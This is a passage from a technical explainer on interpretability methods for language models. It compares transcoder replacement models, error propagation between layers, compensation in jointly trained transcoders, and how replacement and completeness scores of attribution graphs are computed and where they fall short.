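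For newer open models, the main evidence is the KL divergence that Shabalin and Piotrowski measured. They use "replacement" to mean how well the whole substitute matches the original, which suggests that they replaced all the MLPs at once. If so, fully replaced versions of Gemma 3 4B had KL divergences from 0.77 to 4.59, all well above the GPT-2 values. The sparser Gemma Scope 2 version had 3.7 times the KL divergence of the denser one, but only about 1.5 times the FVU at layer 22. Errors could be amplified between layers, or the FVU gap could be wider at layers other than 22.

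Shabalin and Piotrowski found lower KL divergence for Llama and Qwen transcoders than for Gemma 3 transcoders with a similar L0, and they link the difference to Gemma 3's extra normalisation step after each MLP. That explanation is plausible but hard to confirm from this comparison, because different groups trained the transcoders with different methods.

Few other full-replacement results exist. Draye and colleagues evaluate their CLTs on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B by variance explained and graph scores, and Zhuo and colleagues take much the same approach with Qwen3-8B-Base. The graph scores come from models with the errors added back, so they don't measure how much error would accumulate without that correction.

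### Adding the errors back

The recorded errors in the local replacement model remove the last term from the rule for the deviation and leave

$$d_{\ell+1} \approx (I + J_\ell)\,d_\ell$$

Since $d_1 = 0$, the deviation stays zero at every layer, even if later layers would strongly amplify a nonzero deviation. No feature switches on or off because of an earlier error. This would hold even without frozen attention, because identical inputs give identical attention patterns.

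The correction fixes the output without explaining the part of the computation that the transcoders missed. An error node in an attribution graph has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a researcher tracing a path back to one has to stop there. Suppose the transcoders fail to capture the step from "Dallas" to "Texas". The corrected model still answers "Austin", but the information about Texas enters the graph from an error node, with no link back to "Dallas". Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that in many cases there are too many error nodes to trace the important circuits.

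Attribution graphs also freeze attention patterns, so they don't show what determines where the model attends. Ameisen and colleagues gave their model the start of an invented acronym, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". In the graph, the word "National" had almost no influence on the answer, and they suspect this is because it mainly affects where the model attends. An uncorrected run recomputes attention, so it at least tests whether the replacement can produce workable attention patterns by itself.

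The recorded errors are specific to one input, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) also notes, so a researcher who changes "Dallas" to "Oakland" has to run the original model again to get new ones. The corrected model therefore can't predict what the original would do with a new prompt. The uncorrected model can, though the prediction may be wrong.

Suppressing a feature makes the deviation nonzero again, even on the same prompt. The change then spreads through transcoders that may respond differently from the original MLPs, and the recorded errors don't correct for these differences.

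## A controlled test of clean and error-carrying inputs

Bushnaq and colleagues ran the same transcoders on original and altered inputs to find out how much of a full replacement model's error comes from the altered inputs. They report this test in an appendix and ran it mainly to check whether they had been fair to transcoders when comparing them with their own method of splitting up a network's weights.

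### Three ways to insert the transcoders

Let $u_\ell$ be the input to the MLP at layer $\ell$ in the original run, $\tilde{u}_\ell$ the input at the same point in a run with replacements, and $T_\ell$ the transcoder for that layer.

- **Single-layer:** one MLP's output becomes $T_\ell(u_\ell)$, and the other MLPs stay as they are. The result is an average over layers.
- **Clean-input:** every MLP's output becomes $T_\ell(u_\ell)$. The original model runs alongside and supplies the inputs, so no transcoder ever reads an altered stream. The errors still reach the final prediction through the residual stream.
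- **Error-propagating:** every MLP's output becomes $T_\ell(\tilde{u}_\ell)$. This is the uncorrected replacement model.

If each transcoder computed exactly the same function as its MLP, all three protocols would reproduce the original model with no increase in loss. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore expect a mechanistically faithful replacement to score similarly under all three.

With an imperfect replacement, the single-layer score should be lower than the other two, because it includes one layer's error instead of four. The two all-layer scores should be close if the errors are small and each transcoder responds to a changed input roughly as its MLP would. A large gap between them means that the transcoders depend on which stream they read. The first MLP receives the same input either way, so the gap can only come from the later layers.

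### Results

The target is the same four-layer, 67-million-parameter model whose weights Bushnaq and colleagues split up. It was trained on the Pile and has a loss of 2.71 nats. They trained PLTs and CLTs for it on 500 million tokens, using BatchTopK with 8, 16 or 32 active features per layer. The training loss was the KL divergence of the final predictions, with no term for reconstructing each layer's output.

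They trained some sets of transcoders under the clean-input protocol and others under the error-propagating one. They also trained a set of PLTs one layer at a time, with the rest of the network intact. Then they tested each set under all three protocols. The table below shows the results for PLTs. The last column gives the perplexity ratio, $e^{\Delta L}$, for each rise in loss $\Delta L$. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, and is about 15 for the original model.

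| Training | Test | Rise in loss (nats) | Perplexity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-layer | Single-layer | 0.13–0.19 | 1.14–1.21 |
| Single-layer | All four layers | 0.56–0.99 | 1.75–2.69 |
| Clean-input | Clean-input | 0.18 at best | 1.20 |
| Error-propagating | Error-propagating | 0.32 at best | 1.38 |
| Clean-input | Error-propagating | 2.9–3.5 | 18–33 |
| Error-propagating | Clean-input | 1.6–2.2 | 5–9 |

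The sets trained on all layers together did well when tested with the kind of input they were trained on, but very poorly with the other kind. A set trained on clean inputs could keep the perplexity at about 18 when tested with clean inputs, but such sets had perplexities between about 270 and 500 with error-carrying inputs. CLTs followed the same pattern.

The PLTs trained one layer at a time show how errors accumulate without joint training. The single-layer score is an average over four layers, so multiplying it by four gives the sum of the degradations from inserting each PLT separately, 0.52–0.76 nats. Inserting all four together degraded the output by 0.56–0.99 nats. If the ends of the two ranges belong to the same transcoders, the combined degradation is 8–30% above the sum. This estimate is rough because the ranges cover several sparsity levels and their ends may not match. Other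 pairings could put the ratio of combined degradation to sum anywhere from 0.7 to 1.9.

For small errors, KL divergence grows with the square of the error, so unrelated errors of equal size would together add about the sum of their separate increases. Four equal errors pointing the same way would add four times that sum, which is 2.1–3.0 nats here. The measured increase is much closer to the figure for unrelated errors, so ordinary accumulation is fairly mild in this shallow network and can't by itself explain a rise of 3 nats.

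### Compensation between layers

Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that transcoders trained together on the final output learn to compensate for one another's errors. For example, a set trained under the error-propagating protocol learns the earlier transcoders' systematic mistakes along with the true computation. This can happen because the training loss depends only on the final prediction.

The same pair of transcoders can be perfect under one protocol and poor under the others. Suppose the prediction depends on a single number in the residual stream. The first MLP adds 3 to it and the second always adds 5, for a total of 8. The first transcoder adds only 2. The second has learned to add twice the number it reads, which on clean inputs makes up for the missing 1.

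| Run | First layer adds | Second layer reads | Second layer adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Both replaced, clean-input | 2 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Both replaced, error-propagating | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Only the first replaced | 2 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Only the second replaced | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |

If the pair had been trained on error-carrying inputs instead, the second transcoder could have learned to add three times its input. That would give the correct total of 8 on the altered stream, but 11 on the clean one.

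This compensation would mislead anyone tracing a circuit. An attribution graph comes from a local replacement model, which adds each layer's error back, so its transcoders always receive clean inputs. In the example, the graph would contain an error of +1 at the first layer and −1 at the second, and it would attribute 6 to the second layer's features when the real MLP contributed 5. The final answer would be right with any transcoder, so it would not reveal the problem.

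### Comparison with parameter decomposition

Bushnaq and colleagues' own rival method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), raised the loss by 0.32–0.42 nats across all three protocols when they kept every piece of the weights with an estimated importance above zero. They give two reasons for this stability. First, the pieces add up to the original weights and run through the network's own nonlinear functions, so a selection of them is part of the original computation rather than an imitation of it. Second, VPD trains with random subsets of pieces weakened in random subsets of matrices, which covers patterns similar to those in both all-layer protocols.

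VPD does not always have the lowest loss, however. Under the clean-input protocol, PLTs trained for it raised the loss by 0.23 nats with 16 active features per layer and 0.18 with 32, against about 0.42 for VPD. In the single-layer test, the PLTs trained one layer at a time raised the loss by 0.13–0.19 nats, less than half of VPD's increase. Under the error-propagating protocol, the best PLTs reached the lower end of VPD's range. Bushnaq and colleagues regard VPD's higher loss in such cases as a consequence of its faithfulness, since a model that has learned to offset a particular pattern of errors will do better when that pattern occurs.

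The paper's main comparison is more favourable to VPD. In that comparison, the transcoders were trained in the usual way, to reconstruct each layer's output. VPD had a smaller rise in loss at every sparsity level, whether sparsity was measured by active units per matrix, active units per MLP or active parameters. But VPD had been trained on the final output, which the test measured. With matched training objectives, VPD no longer had an advantage at every sparsity level on all three measures.

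The matched test still favours VPD in some ways. Each jointly trained set of transcoders was trained on one protocol, whereas VPD was trained on many kinds of partial replacement. VPD also trained for 400,000 steps on batches of 64 sequences of 512 tokens, or about 13 billion tokens, 26 times as many as the transcoders. A fairer comparison would use a set of transcoders trained for as long as VPD on a random mixture of the three protocols.

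VPD's stability is also puzzling. Replacing one MLP ought to do much less damage than replacing four, as it did for the PLTs, but with VPD both raised the loss by at least 0.32 nats. Elsewhere in the paper, pruning all 24 matrices by the same rule, attention included, raised it by only 0.23 nats. If the protocol test pruned only the MLPs, as the description suggests, then pruning fewer matrices raised the loss more. Different test text might explain this. Another possibility is that some of VPD's pieces offset one another, so that removing only one does damage that removing both would not. VPD's training is meant to prevent this but only partly does. When an optimiser searched for the most damaging way to weaken supposedly unimportant pieces, the KL divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness to such a search wouldn't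 be desirable.

### Compensation or unfamiliar inputs

Unfamiliar inputs could also explain the collapse under a mismatched protocol. Any network can fail on inputs unlike those in its training data, even if its layers never learned to cancel each other's errors. A clean-trained transcoder receives such inputs when it reads an altered stream, as does an error-trained one when it reads the original stream.

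The PLTs trained one layer at a time help separate the explanations. They used the same KL loss and also never received an altered stream during training, yet inserting all four increased the loss by less than 1 nat. Unfamiliar inputs alone therefore don't cause a collapse. They may still contribute, because a jointly trained set can make larger errors at each layer as long as the final prediction is right. Its altered stream could then be much further from the original, giving the later transcoders less familiar inputs. Measuring the error at each layer of the jointly trained sets would show how far their streams are from the original.

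BatchTopK might add a little to the effect. Zhuo and colleagues found that a CLT's FVU rose by about 2 percentage points when fixed thresholds replaced selection across a batch. If the tests used thresholds fitted to one kind of input, the number of active features could also differ on the other kind. An effect of about 2 points is far too small to explain a tenfold increase in the loss of fidelity.

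The distinction matters less than it might seem for circuit tracing, because a transcoder that gives the wrong output on the original network's own activations is a poor model of that layer, whatever the cause. The error-trained sets fail in this way. The clean-trained sets are harder to judge, because a set can pass the clean-input test as a whole even when its individual layers are wrong.

This finding applies to transcoders trained together on the output alone, in a network with only four layers. It doesn't show that the transcoders in common use compensate for each other. Most of those, including the CLTs that Ameisen and colleagues trained, learn to reproduce the true MLP output at every layer, so a correction for another layer's mistake would count as an error. Transcoders in a deeper network would have more opportunities to compensate, but their corrections could also go wrong in more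 places.

### Other dictionaries trained on the output

The idea of training a dictionary on the model's output goes back to Braun, Taylor and colleagues' *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024). They inserted a single sparse autoencoder (SAE) halfway through GPT-2 small and trained it on KL divergence, with a sparsity penalty but no reconstruction term. It needed 27.5 active features per token to keep the rise in loss to about 0.14 nats, compared with 69.4 for an SAE trained on reconstruction.

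The KL-trained SAE left the activations at every later layer much further from the original than the ordinary SAE did, although the network's predictions were equally good. Its features also varied considerably between training runs. Braun and colleagues then added a penalty for errors in the activations at later layers, which largely solved both problems. The SAE trained with this penalty used 36.8 features on average and raised the loss by 0.125 nats.

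The network contained only one dictionary, so that dictionary could not have been offsetting another's errors. Training on the output alone therefore allows a different computation even without compensation between dictionaries. The VPD paper reports similar evidence. It compares training runs by matching each feature with the most similar one from another run and averaging the cosine similarities. The average was 0.81 for PLTs trained on reconstruction but 0.44 for PLTs trained on KL divergence one layer at a time. VPD's own pieces scored about 0.5, so by this measure they are not much more reproducible than the KL-trained features.

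The 2026 experiment trained its transcoders on KL divergence alone. The 2024 result also suggests testing them with the penalty on later activations that had worked for the SAE. That penalty might have made the gap between the protocols much smaller.

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*. Hu also co-wrote the VPD paper. They studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B. At each of the 28 layers, they kept the MLP from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and added a small transcoder, called an adapter, to supply the difference made by fine-tuning. They trained all the adapters together on error-carrying inputs, with a loss that combined output KL divergence, the residual-stream error at each layer, and a "bridging" loss.

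The bridging loss penalises dependence between layers. At each training step, Hu and colleagues pick a random layer, run one model up to that layer and pass its residual stream to the remaining layers of the other. They do this in both directions and compare the final predictions with the reasoning model's. The bridging loss covers only mixtures with a single switch between models, out of the $2^{28}$ (about 268 million) possible ways to mix original and replaced layers in a 28-layer model.

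They then replaced only the first $k$ layers, only the last $k$, or a single layer. The KL divergence was always lower than with every layer replaced, and it fell steadily as they restored more original layers. If the adapters had depended on offsetting each other's errors, restoring a layer could have removed a needed correction and made the predictions worse. The bridging loss had directly trained the adapters for the first two kinds of replacement, so the single-layer results are more independent evidence.

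An adapter set trained without the bridging loss still had low error in the residual stream, but its KL divergence under partial replacement rose substantially, most of all when the last $k$ layers were replaced. In that arrangement, layers trained on error-carrying inputs receive a clean stream, as the error-trained PLTs did in the clean-input test. Here the clean and error-carrying streams were close together, which makes unfamiliar inputs a less likely explanation and dependence between layers a more likely one. A penalty on intermediate activations may therefore not be enough by itself.

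This is encouraging for joint training, but the adapters had an easier task than full transcoders because they modelled only the effect of fine-tuning. Without adapters, the reasoning model with the older MLPs already predicted the same top token as the real one 71.5% of the time. Adapters with an average of 0.1 active features per layer raised this to 86.4%, and those with about 10 raised it to 90.8%. Nobody has shown that a bridging loss works as well when sparse features replace whole MLPs.

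Improvement after training on KL divergence can have causes other than compensation. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) trained SAEs on reconstruction, then fine-tuned them on an equal mixture of reconstruction error and KL divergence for the last 25 million tokens. This removed 20–50% of the rise in loss. Small trainable additions after the SAE achieved about 60% of the same gain, but they helped very little when added to an SAE that had already been fine-tuned. Karvonen infers that all these methods correct the same simple error left by ordinary training. The linear correction that Shabalin and Piotrowski applied to pruned neurons could be another example, since it improved the predictions while the FVU stayed well above that of transcoders.

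Either account could explain why fine-tuning the skip transcoders in GPT-2 lowered their KL divergence but not their FVU. The single-layer protocol could help decide between them. If fine-tuning corrected a simple error in each transcoder, the predictions should also improve when only one transcoder is in place. If the transcoders learned to offset each other's errors, the gain should shrink or disappear in that test.

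## Replacement and completeness scores of attribution graphs

The replacement and completeness scores both measure how much of a model's output can be traced back to the prompt through features, and how much comes from error terms that nobody can interpret. Researchers compute them on an attribution graph, which maps the linear effects in the local replacement model for one prompt. Comparing this model's predictions with the original model's would reveal nothing, because they are always the same.

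### Building the graph

The graph has four types of node:

- Token nodes, one for each token of the prompt. Each stands for the vector with which the network starts at that position.
- Feature nodes, one for each active feature at each position. A feature that is active on three tokens has three nodes.
- Error nodes, one for each layer and position. Each stands for the part of the MLP's output that the transcoder missed.
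- Output nodes, one for each next token that the researcher wants to explain. Each stands for that token's logit.

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes open-source software for building these graphs. By default, each graph includes the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if fewer make up 95% of the probability. Zhuo and colleagues include only the most likely token.

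An edge runs from a token, feature or error node to a later feature or output node. Its weight is the amount that the source directly adds to the target's input. For a source feature $s$ at layer $\ell_s$ and a target $t$ at layer $\ell_t$, the weight is

$$E_{t,s} = a_s \sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1} r_t^\top J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, d_{s,\ell}$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, $d_{s,\ell}$ is its writing direction for layer $\ell$, and $r_t$ is the target's reading direction. The matrix $J_{\ell \to \ell_t}$ carries a vector forward along the residual stream and through the frozen attention heads, but not through any other MLP. A PLT feature writes to only one layer, so its sum has a single term. For a token or error node, the node's own vector replaces the activation and writing direction.

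With attention and normalisation frozen, the weights of a feature's incoming edges sum exactly to its value before the activation function, apart from any constant offset. One backward pass through the network finds all the incoming edges of one node, so the number of passes grows with the number of active features. The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges.

### Influence along all paths

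A single edge shows only a direct effect. "Dallas" may also affect "Austin" through a Texas feature, so researchers need to combine the effects along every path. Ameisen and colleagues first take the absolute value of each edge weight and divide by the total for that target:

$$A_{t,s} = \frac{|E_{t,s}|}{\sum_{s'} |E_{t,s'}|}$$

Each entry of $A$ is the share of a target's input that comes from one source, so a node's incoming shares sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. The matrix $A^2$ adds up the strengths of all two-step paths between each pair of nodes, $A^3$ those of all three-step paths, and so on. The total influence of one node on another is therefore an entry of

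$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The closed form follows because $(I - A)(I + A + A^2 + \cdots) = I$. Edges only run forward through the network, so no path can return to its start. The powers of $A$ therefore eventually become zero, and the inverse always exists.

Here is a made-up graph for the Dallas prompt, with one token, one feature, two errors and one output:

| Edge | Weight | Share of the target's input |
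|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" token → Texas feature | +6 | 0.75 |
| Early error → Texas feature | +2 | 0.25 |
| Texas feature → "Austin" output | +5 | 0.50 |
| "Dallas" token → "Austin" output | +3 | 0.30 |
| Late error → "Austin" output | −2 | 0.20 |

The token influences the output directly with strength 0.30 and through the Texas feature with strength 0.50 × 0.75 = 0.375, for a total of 0.675. The early error has an influence of 0.50 × 0.25 = 0.125, and the late error has an influence of 0.20. These three influences sum to 1 because every path back from the output ends at a token or an error.

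### The two scores

The replacement score is the share of this influence that starts at tokens. For one output node $o$,

$$\text{replacement} = \sum_{s\,\in\,\text{tokens}} B_{o,s} = 1 - \sum_{s\,\in\,\text{errors}} B_{o,s}$$

To compute the replacement score for a graph with several output nodes, researchers weight each output node by its probability, then divide the influence of the tokens by the combined influence of tokens and errors. The score in the example is 0.675. An edge directly from a token to an output counts in full even though it passes through no features, so a transcoder whose features never activated could still score above zero.

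Completeness looks at one node at a time. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, describe it as the fraction of incoming edges that come from features rather than errors, weighted by influence on the output. Inputs that come directly from tokens also count as explained. If $\varepsilon_v$ is the share of node $v$'s input that comes from errors, and $b_v$ is the node's influence on the output (1 for the output node itself), then

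$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_v b_v\,(1 - \varepsilon_v)}{\sum_v b_v}$$

In the example, the output has a weight of 1 and takes 20% of its input from errors, while the Texas feature has a weight of 0.5 and takes 25%. The completeness score is (0.80 + 0.5 × 0.75) / 1.5 = 0.78.

The difference between the scores is easier to see as a random walk. Start at the output and keep stepping back to one of the current node's inputs, chosen with probability equal to its share, until you reach a token or an error. The replacement score is the probability of ending at a token. Completeness is the share of all steps, over many walks, that do not land on an error. If the average walk takes $m$ steps, the two scores are related by

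$$1 - \text{replacement} = m\,(1 - \text{completeness})$$

In the example, $m$ is 1.5, and 1.5 × 0.217 = 0.325. A graph can therefore have a high completeness score and a much lower replacement score if its paths are long. Ameisen and colleagues describe completeness as giving more partial credit than replacement.

The verbal definitions leave open whether the completeness average includes token and error nodes, which have no inputs. Software can leave them out or treat them as having no error among their inputs. Including them would raise completeness in the example from 0.78 to 0.87 without changing the replacement score. Completeness scores from different software are comparable only if the software handles these nodes the same way.

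### Path length

Suppose a graph is a single chain from a token to the output, and every node on it takes a share $r$ of its input from errors. For a chain of $k$ steps,

$$\text{completeness} = 1 - r, \qquad \text{replacement} = (1 - r)^k$$

With $r = 0.2$, completeness is 0.80 for a chain of any length. The replacement score is 0.64 for two steps, 0.41 for four, and 0.21 for seven, which is the number of features in the Copenhagen path that PLTs produced.

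CLTs get higher replacement scores mainly because they can use a single feature where PLTs produce a chain of near-identical features, each of which takes in some error.

To measure path length, Ameisen and colleagues add up the influence of tokens through paths of at most $\ell$ steps:

$$P_\ell = \sum_{s\,\in\,\text{tokens}} \bigl(A + A^2 + \cdots + A^\ell\bigr)_{o,s}$$

As $\ell$ grows, $P_\ell$ rises towards the replacement score, so dividing $P_\ell$ by that score gives the share of token influence that arrives within $\ell$ steps. The average path length excludes paths that end at an error. In the Dallas example, one-step paths contribute 0.30 to the replacement score and two-step paths contribute 0.375, which gives an average of 1.56 steps.

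The earlier averages of 2.3 steps for a CLT and 3.7 for PLTs come from one pair of example graphs for a prompt about capital cities. The CLT and the set of PLTs each had 10 million features in total. Ameisen and colleagues also found shorter paths with the CLT over a set of ordinary text prompts, but they show that result only as a chart.

### Anthropic's scores

The best-known scores also come from a single prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model continues with "telephone". The graph from the 10-million-feature CLT had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With PLTs of the same total size, the completeness score was 0.78 and the replacement score was 0.37. People can easily mistake these figures for averages because they appear directly below a comparison of averages. Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graphs they display, and it is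 unclear whether they computed these scores before or after pruning.

As the chain predicts, the two graphs lose a similar share to errors at each step, but the PLT graph has a much lower replacement score. With steps of 0.80 and 0.78 and path lengths of 2.3 and 3.7, the formula gives replacement scores of 0.60 and 0.40, close to the reported 0.61 and 0.37. The agreement is partly luck, because the path lengths come from a different prompt and real graphs branch.

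Ameisen and colleagues also averaged the scores of unpruned graphs over 260 prompts from the Pile, chosen to exclude trivial predictions. They plot the averages but don't list the values. Switching from PLTs to CLTs improved the scores most. Adding features also helped a lot, but with diminishing returns. They use the scores to compare dictionaries and to find prompts where the method works badly, but don't consider the scores fundamental quantities to optimise.

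The advantage of CLTs looks smaller in a fairer comparison. In the joint report from several interpretability groups, Lindsey and colleagues trained PLTs and CLTs on GPT-2 small with roughly equal numbers of parameters, giving PLTs about 131,000 features per layer and CLTs about 33,000. On 260 curated prompts, CLTs generally had higher replacement scores at a given L0, but the researchers describe PLTs as "not dramatically worse". GPT-2 small also has only 12 layers, so its PLT chains can't be as long as those in an 18-layer model.

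### Later scores

Draye and colleagues report a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95 for their CLTs on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. The mean L0 was 10.0 for GPT-2 and 22.5 for Llama, probably per layer, although they don't specify this. They also don't say which prompts they used to compute the scores. Their one example graph, for the prompt 'The opposite of "large" is', has a replacement score of 0.77. That prompt is short and easy, and if the others were similar, the reported scores would be higher than on ordinary text.

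Zhuo and colleagues give the most complete set of numbers, from the four CLTs they trained on Qwen3-8B-Base. They used the same 100 held-out prompts for all four. They chose prompts where the model correctly predicts the next token with a probability below about 82%, and where that token is rare in the training corpus and absent from the earlier text.

| Method | Total L0 | FVU | Completeness | Replacement |
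|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 0.902 | 0.617 |
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 0.897 | 0.589 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.04% | 0.889 | 0.578 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.64% | 0.894 | 0.577 |

Moving from Per-Layer to Cross-Layer TopK lowered the FVU by only 2% in relative terms, but lowered the influence of errors by nearly a tenth, from 42.3% to 38.3%. One possible reason is that Cross-Layer TopK improved the middle layers at the expense of the last ones. An error in a middle layer can reach the output through many later features, so it may affect the graph more than it affects an average over layers. The study reports no range across prompts or training runs, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

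JumpReLU came second on both scores despite having the worst FVU. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active features, which gives the graph more paths that avoid errors.

The Qwen graphs have a completeness score of 0.90, compared with 0.80 for Anthropic's CLT on the telephone prompt, yet their replacement scores are almost the same. The relation between the two scores implies that the average walk takes about 3.9 steps in the Qwen graphs and 1.95 in the telephone graph. Paths could well be longer in a network with 36 layers instead of 18. The difference in length might also come from how nodes without inputs are treated. If the Qwen scores include these nodes in the average, the walks take only about 2.9 steps. The replacement score doesn't depend on this choice, so it is safer to compare between papers.

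First tokens may cause problems here too. Nearly all the outlier tokens that Zhuo and colleagues discarded in training were first tokens. In the graph test, a large error on a prompt's first token could affect later positions through attention. Lindsey and colleagues avoided a similar problem on GPT-2 by putting a special marker before each prompt, so that the extreme activations fell on the marker, and leaving the marker out of the attribution.

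In the GPT-2 experiments, transcoders of the same design generally had higher replacement scores when their reconstruction error was lower. But skip transcoders had lower replacement scores than ordinary transcoders with the same reconstruction error. A skip connection passes on everything in its input, including errors from earlier layers. All of this output can improve FVU, but only the part that traces back to tokens improves the replacement score. On Llama 3.2 1B, skip PLTs also had lower replacement scores than ordinary PLTs at the same reconstruction error, but higher scores at a given L0 because their reconstruction was so much better.

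### Graphs built from neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski built graphs from the MLP neurons of Gemma 3 4B, keeping only the most active neurons, and compared the graphs' replacement scores with those of transcoders at the same L0. They used 30 short sequences from the Pile, each followed by a rare token that had not appeared earlier and that the model predicted correctly.

With 10 to 100 active units per token (probably counted per layer), Gemma Scope 2 transcoders scored higher than the network's own neurons, but standard TopK transcoders did not. So at a practical level of sparsity, a learned dictionary does not necessarily explain more of the graph than the neurons do. The exact values appear only in a chart, and the sample was small, at 30 prompts.

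The two kinds of graph also overlap. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that, in the last third of the layers, features that match a single neuron made up at least 40% of the feature nodes for all but one of the transcoders they tested, and about 38% for the exception. The share was lower in early layers, at no more than a third.

A graph that includes every MLP neuron has a replacement score of exactly 1, because the neurons reproduce each MLP's output completely. The error nodes are therefore zero, and every path leads back to a token. But the graph is useless as an explanation, because it has thousands of active nodes per layer at each position, and many of them are hard to interpret. A replacement score is therefore informative only alongside the L0 and a measure of how interpretable the features are.

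### Pruning

Even a graph built from sparse features is too large to read, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it in two stages:

1. Rank the nodes by their influence on the output, and keep the most influential ones until they account for 80% of the total.
2. Recompute the influences in the smaller graph. Score each edge by its share of the target's input times the target's influence, and keep the strongest edges until they account for 98% of the total.

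Pruning with these default thresholds typically leaves about 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges. Ameisen and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand to make graphs readable.

Removing a node from a graph also removes part of the explanation, so researchers score pruned graphs more strictly by counting removed nodes as errors. Lindsey and colleagues add each removed node's contributions to the error node at the same layer and position, then take absolute values. Because of this order, two removed features with opposite effects partly cancel and add less to the error than they would separately.

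Ameisen and colleagues show the effect on a prompt in which the model completes the acronym of "The International Advanced Security Group":

| Share of node influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning the graph from 236 nodes to 137 lowers completeness by only 0.04, while pruning it from 55 to 27 lowers completeness by 0.12. The nodes that remain after heavy pruning each have more influence, so removing them reduces completeness more.

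Researchers can also get a small graph by training a sparser transcoder instead of relying on pruning alone. Lindsey and colleagues compared the two approaches on GPT-2 and found that combining them worked best. They estimate that the training L0 should be about 5 to 10 times the number of active features per token wanted in the final graph, with pruning then reducing the graph to that number.

People usually simplify the result further by selecting and grouping features by hand. Birardi and Paulo compared a manual selection with an automatic one on the Dallas prompt, using Gemma 2 2B and a CLT with about 2.5 million features in total. Their automatic method tests each feature on a few related prompts and groups the features that respond to the same concept.

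| Version of the Dallas graph | Features | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic grouping | 458 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Selection by hand | 21 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

In the hand-made version, 70% of the influence on the output passes through something outside the explanation, but that doesn't make the 21 features a bad choice. When Birardi and Paulo suppressed the features for another state and activated those for Dallas, Texas and Austin, the answer changed to "Austin" for 38 of 49 states with the hand-made groups and 40 with the automatic ones. Random features never produced the change. A short explanation can include the features that determine the answer and still omit most of the supporting computation. For this reason, Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't score their simplified diagrams, which omit necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that recognise a maths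 problem.

### Sign and cancellation

Taking absolute values treats an input that suppresses a node like one that activates it. In the Dallas example, the late error lowers the "Austin" logit, but it reduces the replacement score as much as if it had raised the logit. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero instead, which would remove the late error from the example and raise the replacement score from 0.675 to 0.84 without any improvement in the transcoder.

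Absolute values also favour features over errors when contributions cancel. Each feature is a separate node, while everything that the transcoder missed at one layer and position is a single node. Opposing parts of an error cancel before anyone takes the absolute value, but opposing features do not. Suppose a transcoder and its error each add 1 to a later node's input:

| Contributions from features | Contribution from the error | Error's share |
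|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 50% |
| +10 and −9 | +1 | 5% |

The reconstruction is equally good in both rows, but the second transcoder appears to explain 95% of the input. This may partly explain why completeness can reach 0.90 when the FVU is 27%, meaning the error is about half as long as the output's typical deviation from its mean. It could also have helped JumpReLU, whose extra features have more opportunities to cancel one another. A simple check would be to sum the signed contributions of all features at each layer before taking absolute values and see how far the scores fall.

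### What the graph leaves out

The scores cover only the computation that the graph represents, which excludes why the model attends to particular tokens. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". The graph correctly traces the answer "Sally" to the earlier word "Sally", but it doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it had followed "Aunt". Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the text around option B without showing how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Graphs like these could have a replacement score near 1, because every path leads back to a token, and still miss the step that the researcher wanted to understand.

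Standard attribution graphs also leave out inactive features, which doesn't lower the replacement or completeness score. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, has features for being unable to answer, and recognising a familiar name suppresses them. The model answers a question about a famous person partly because these features are inactive, but the graph doesn't show them.

Finally, the scores come from a model with the errors added back, so they don't measure how the model would behave without those errors. Suppose features traced back to tokens contribute 9 to the "Austin" logit and an error contributes 1, while "Houston" gets 9.5 from features alone. The replacement score for "Austin" is 0.9, but removing the error changes the answer to "Houston". Researchers can make the graph more sensitive to such cases by explaining the difference between two logits, which Hanna and colleagues' software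 allows. Without error correction, the replacement model built from the CLT that scored 0.61 on the telephone prompt agreed with the original model on only half of the test prompts.

The two kinds of measure can move in opposite directions. Fine-tuning the skip PLTs brought their uncorrected predictions closer to GPT-2's but lowered their replacement score from 0.723 to 0.705. The drop is small, but the score should have risen if it measured how well the features work without correction. Lindsey and colleagues had hoped that fine-tuning would make the error nodes less important, and they abandoned it when it did not.

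## Perturbation tests of the replacement model

A replacement model can match the original network's output on every ordinary input but respond differently to an internal change. To test for this, researchers perturb both models by making the same small change in each, such as weakening one feature, and compare the effects on later layers. They can also make the change only in the original and compare the result with the effect they predicted from an attribution graph.

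### A two-step circuit that becomes one step

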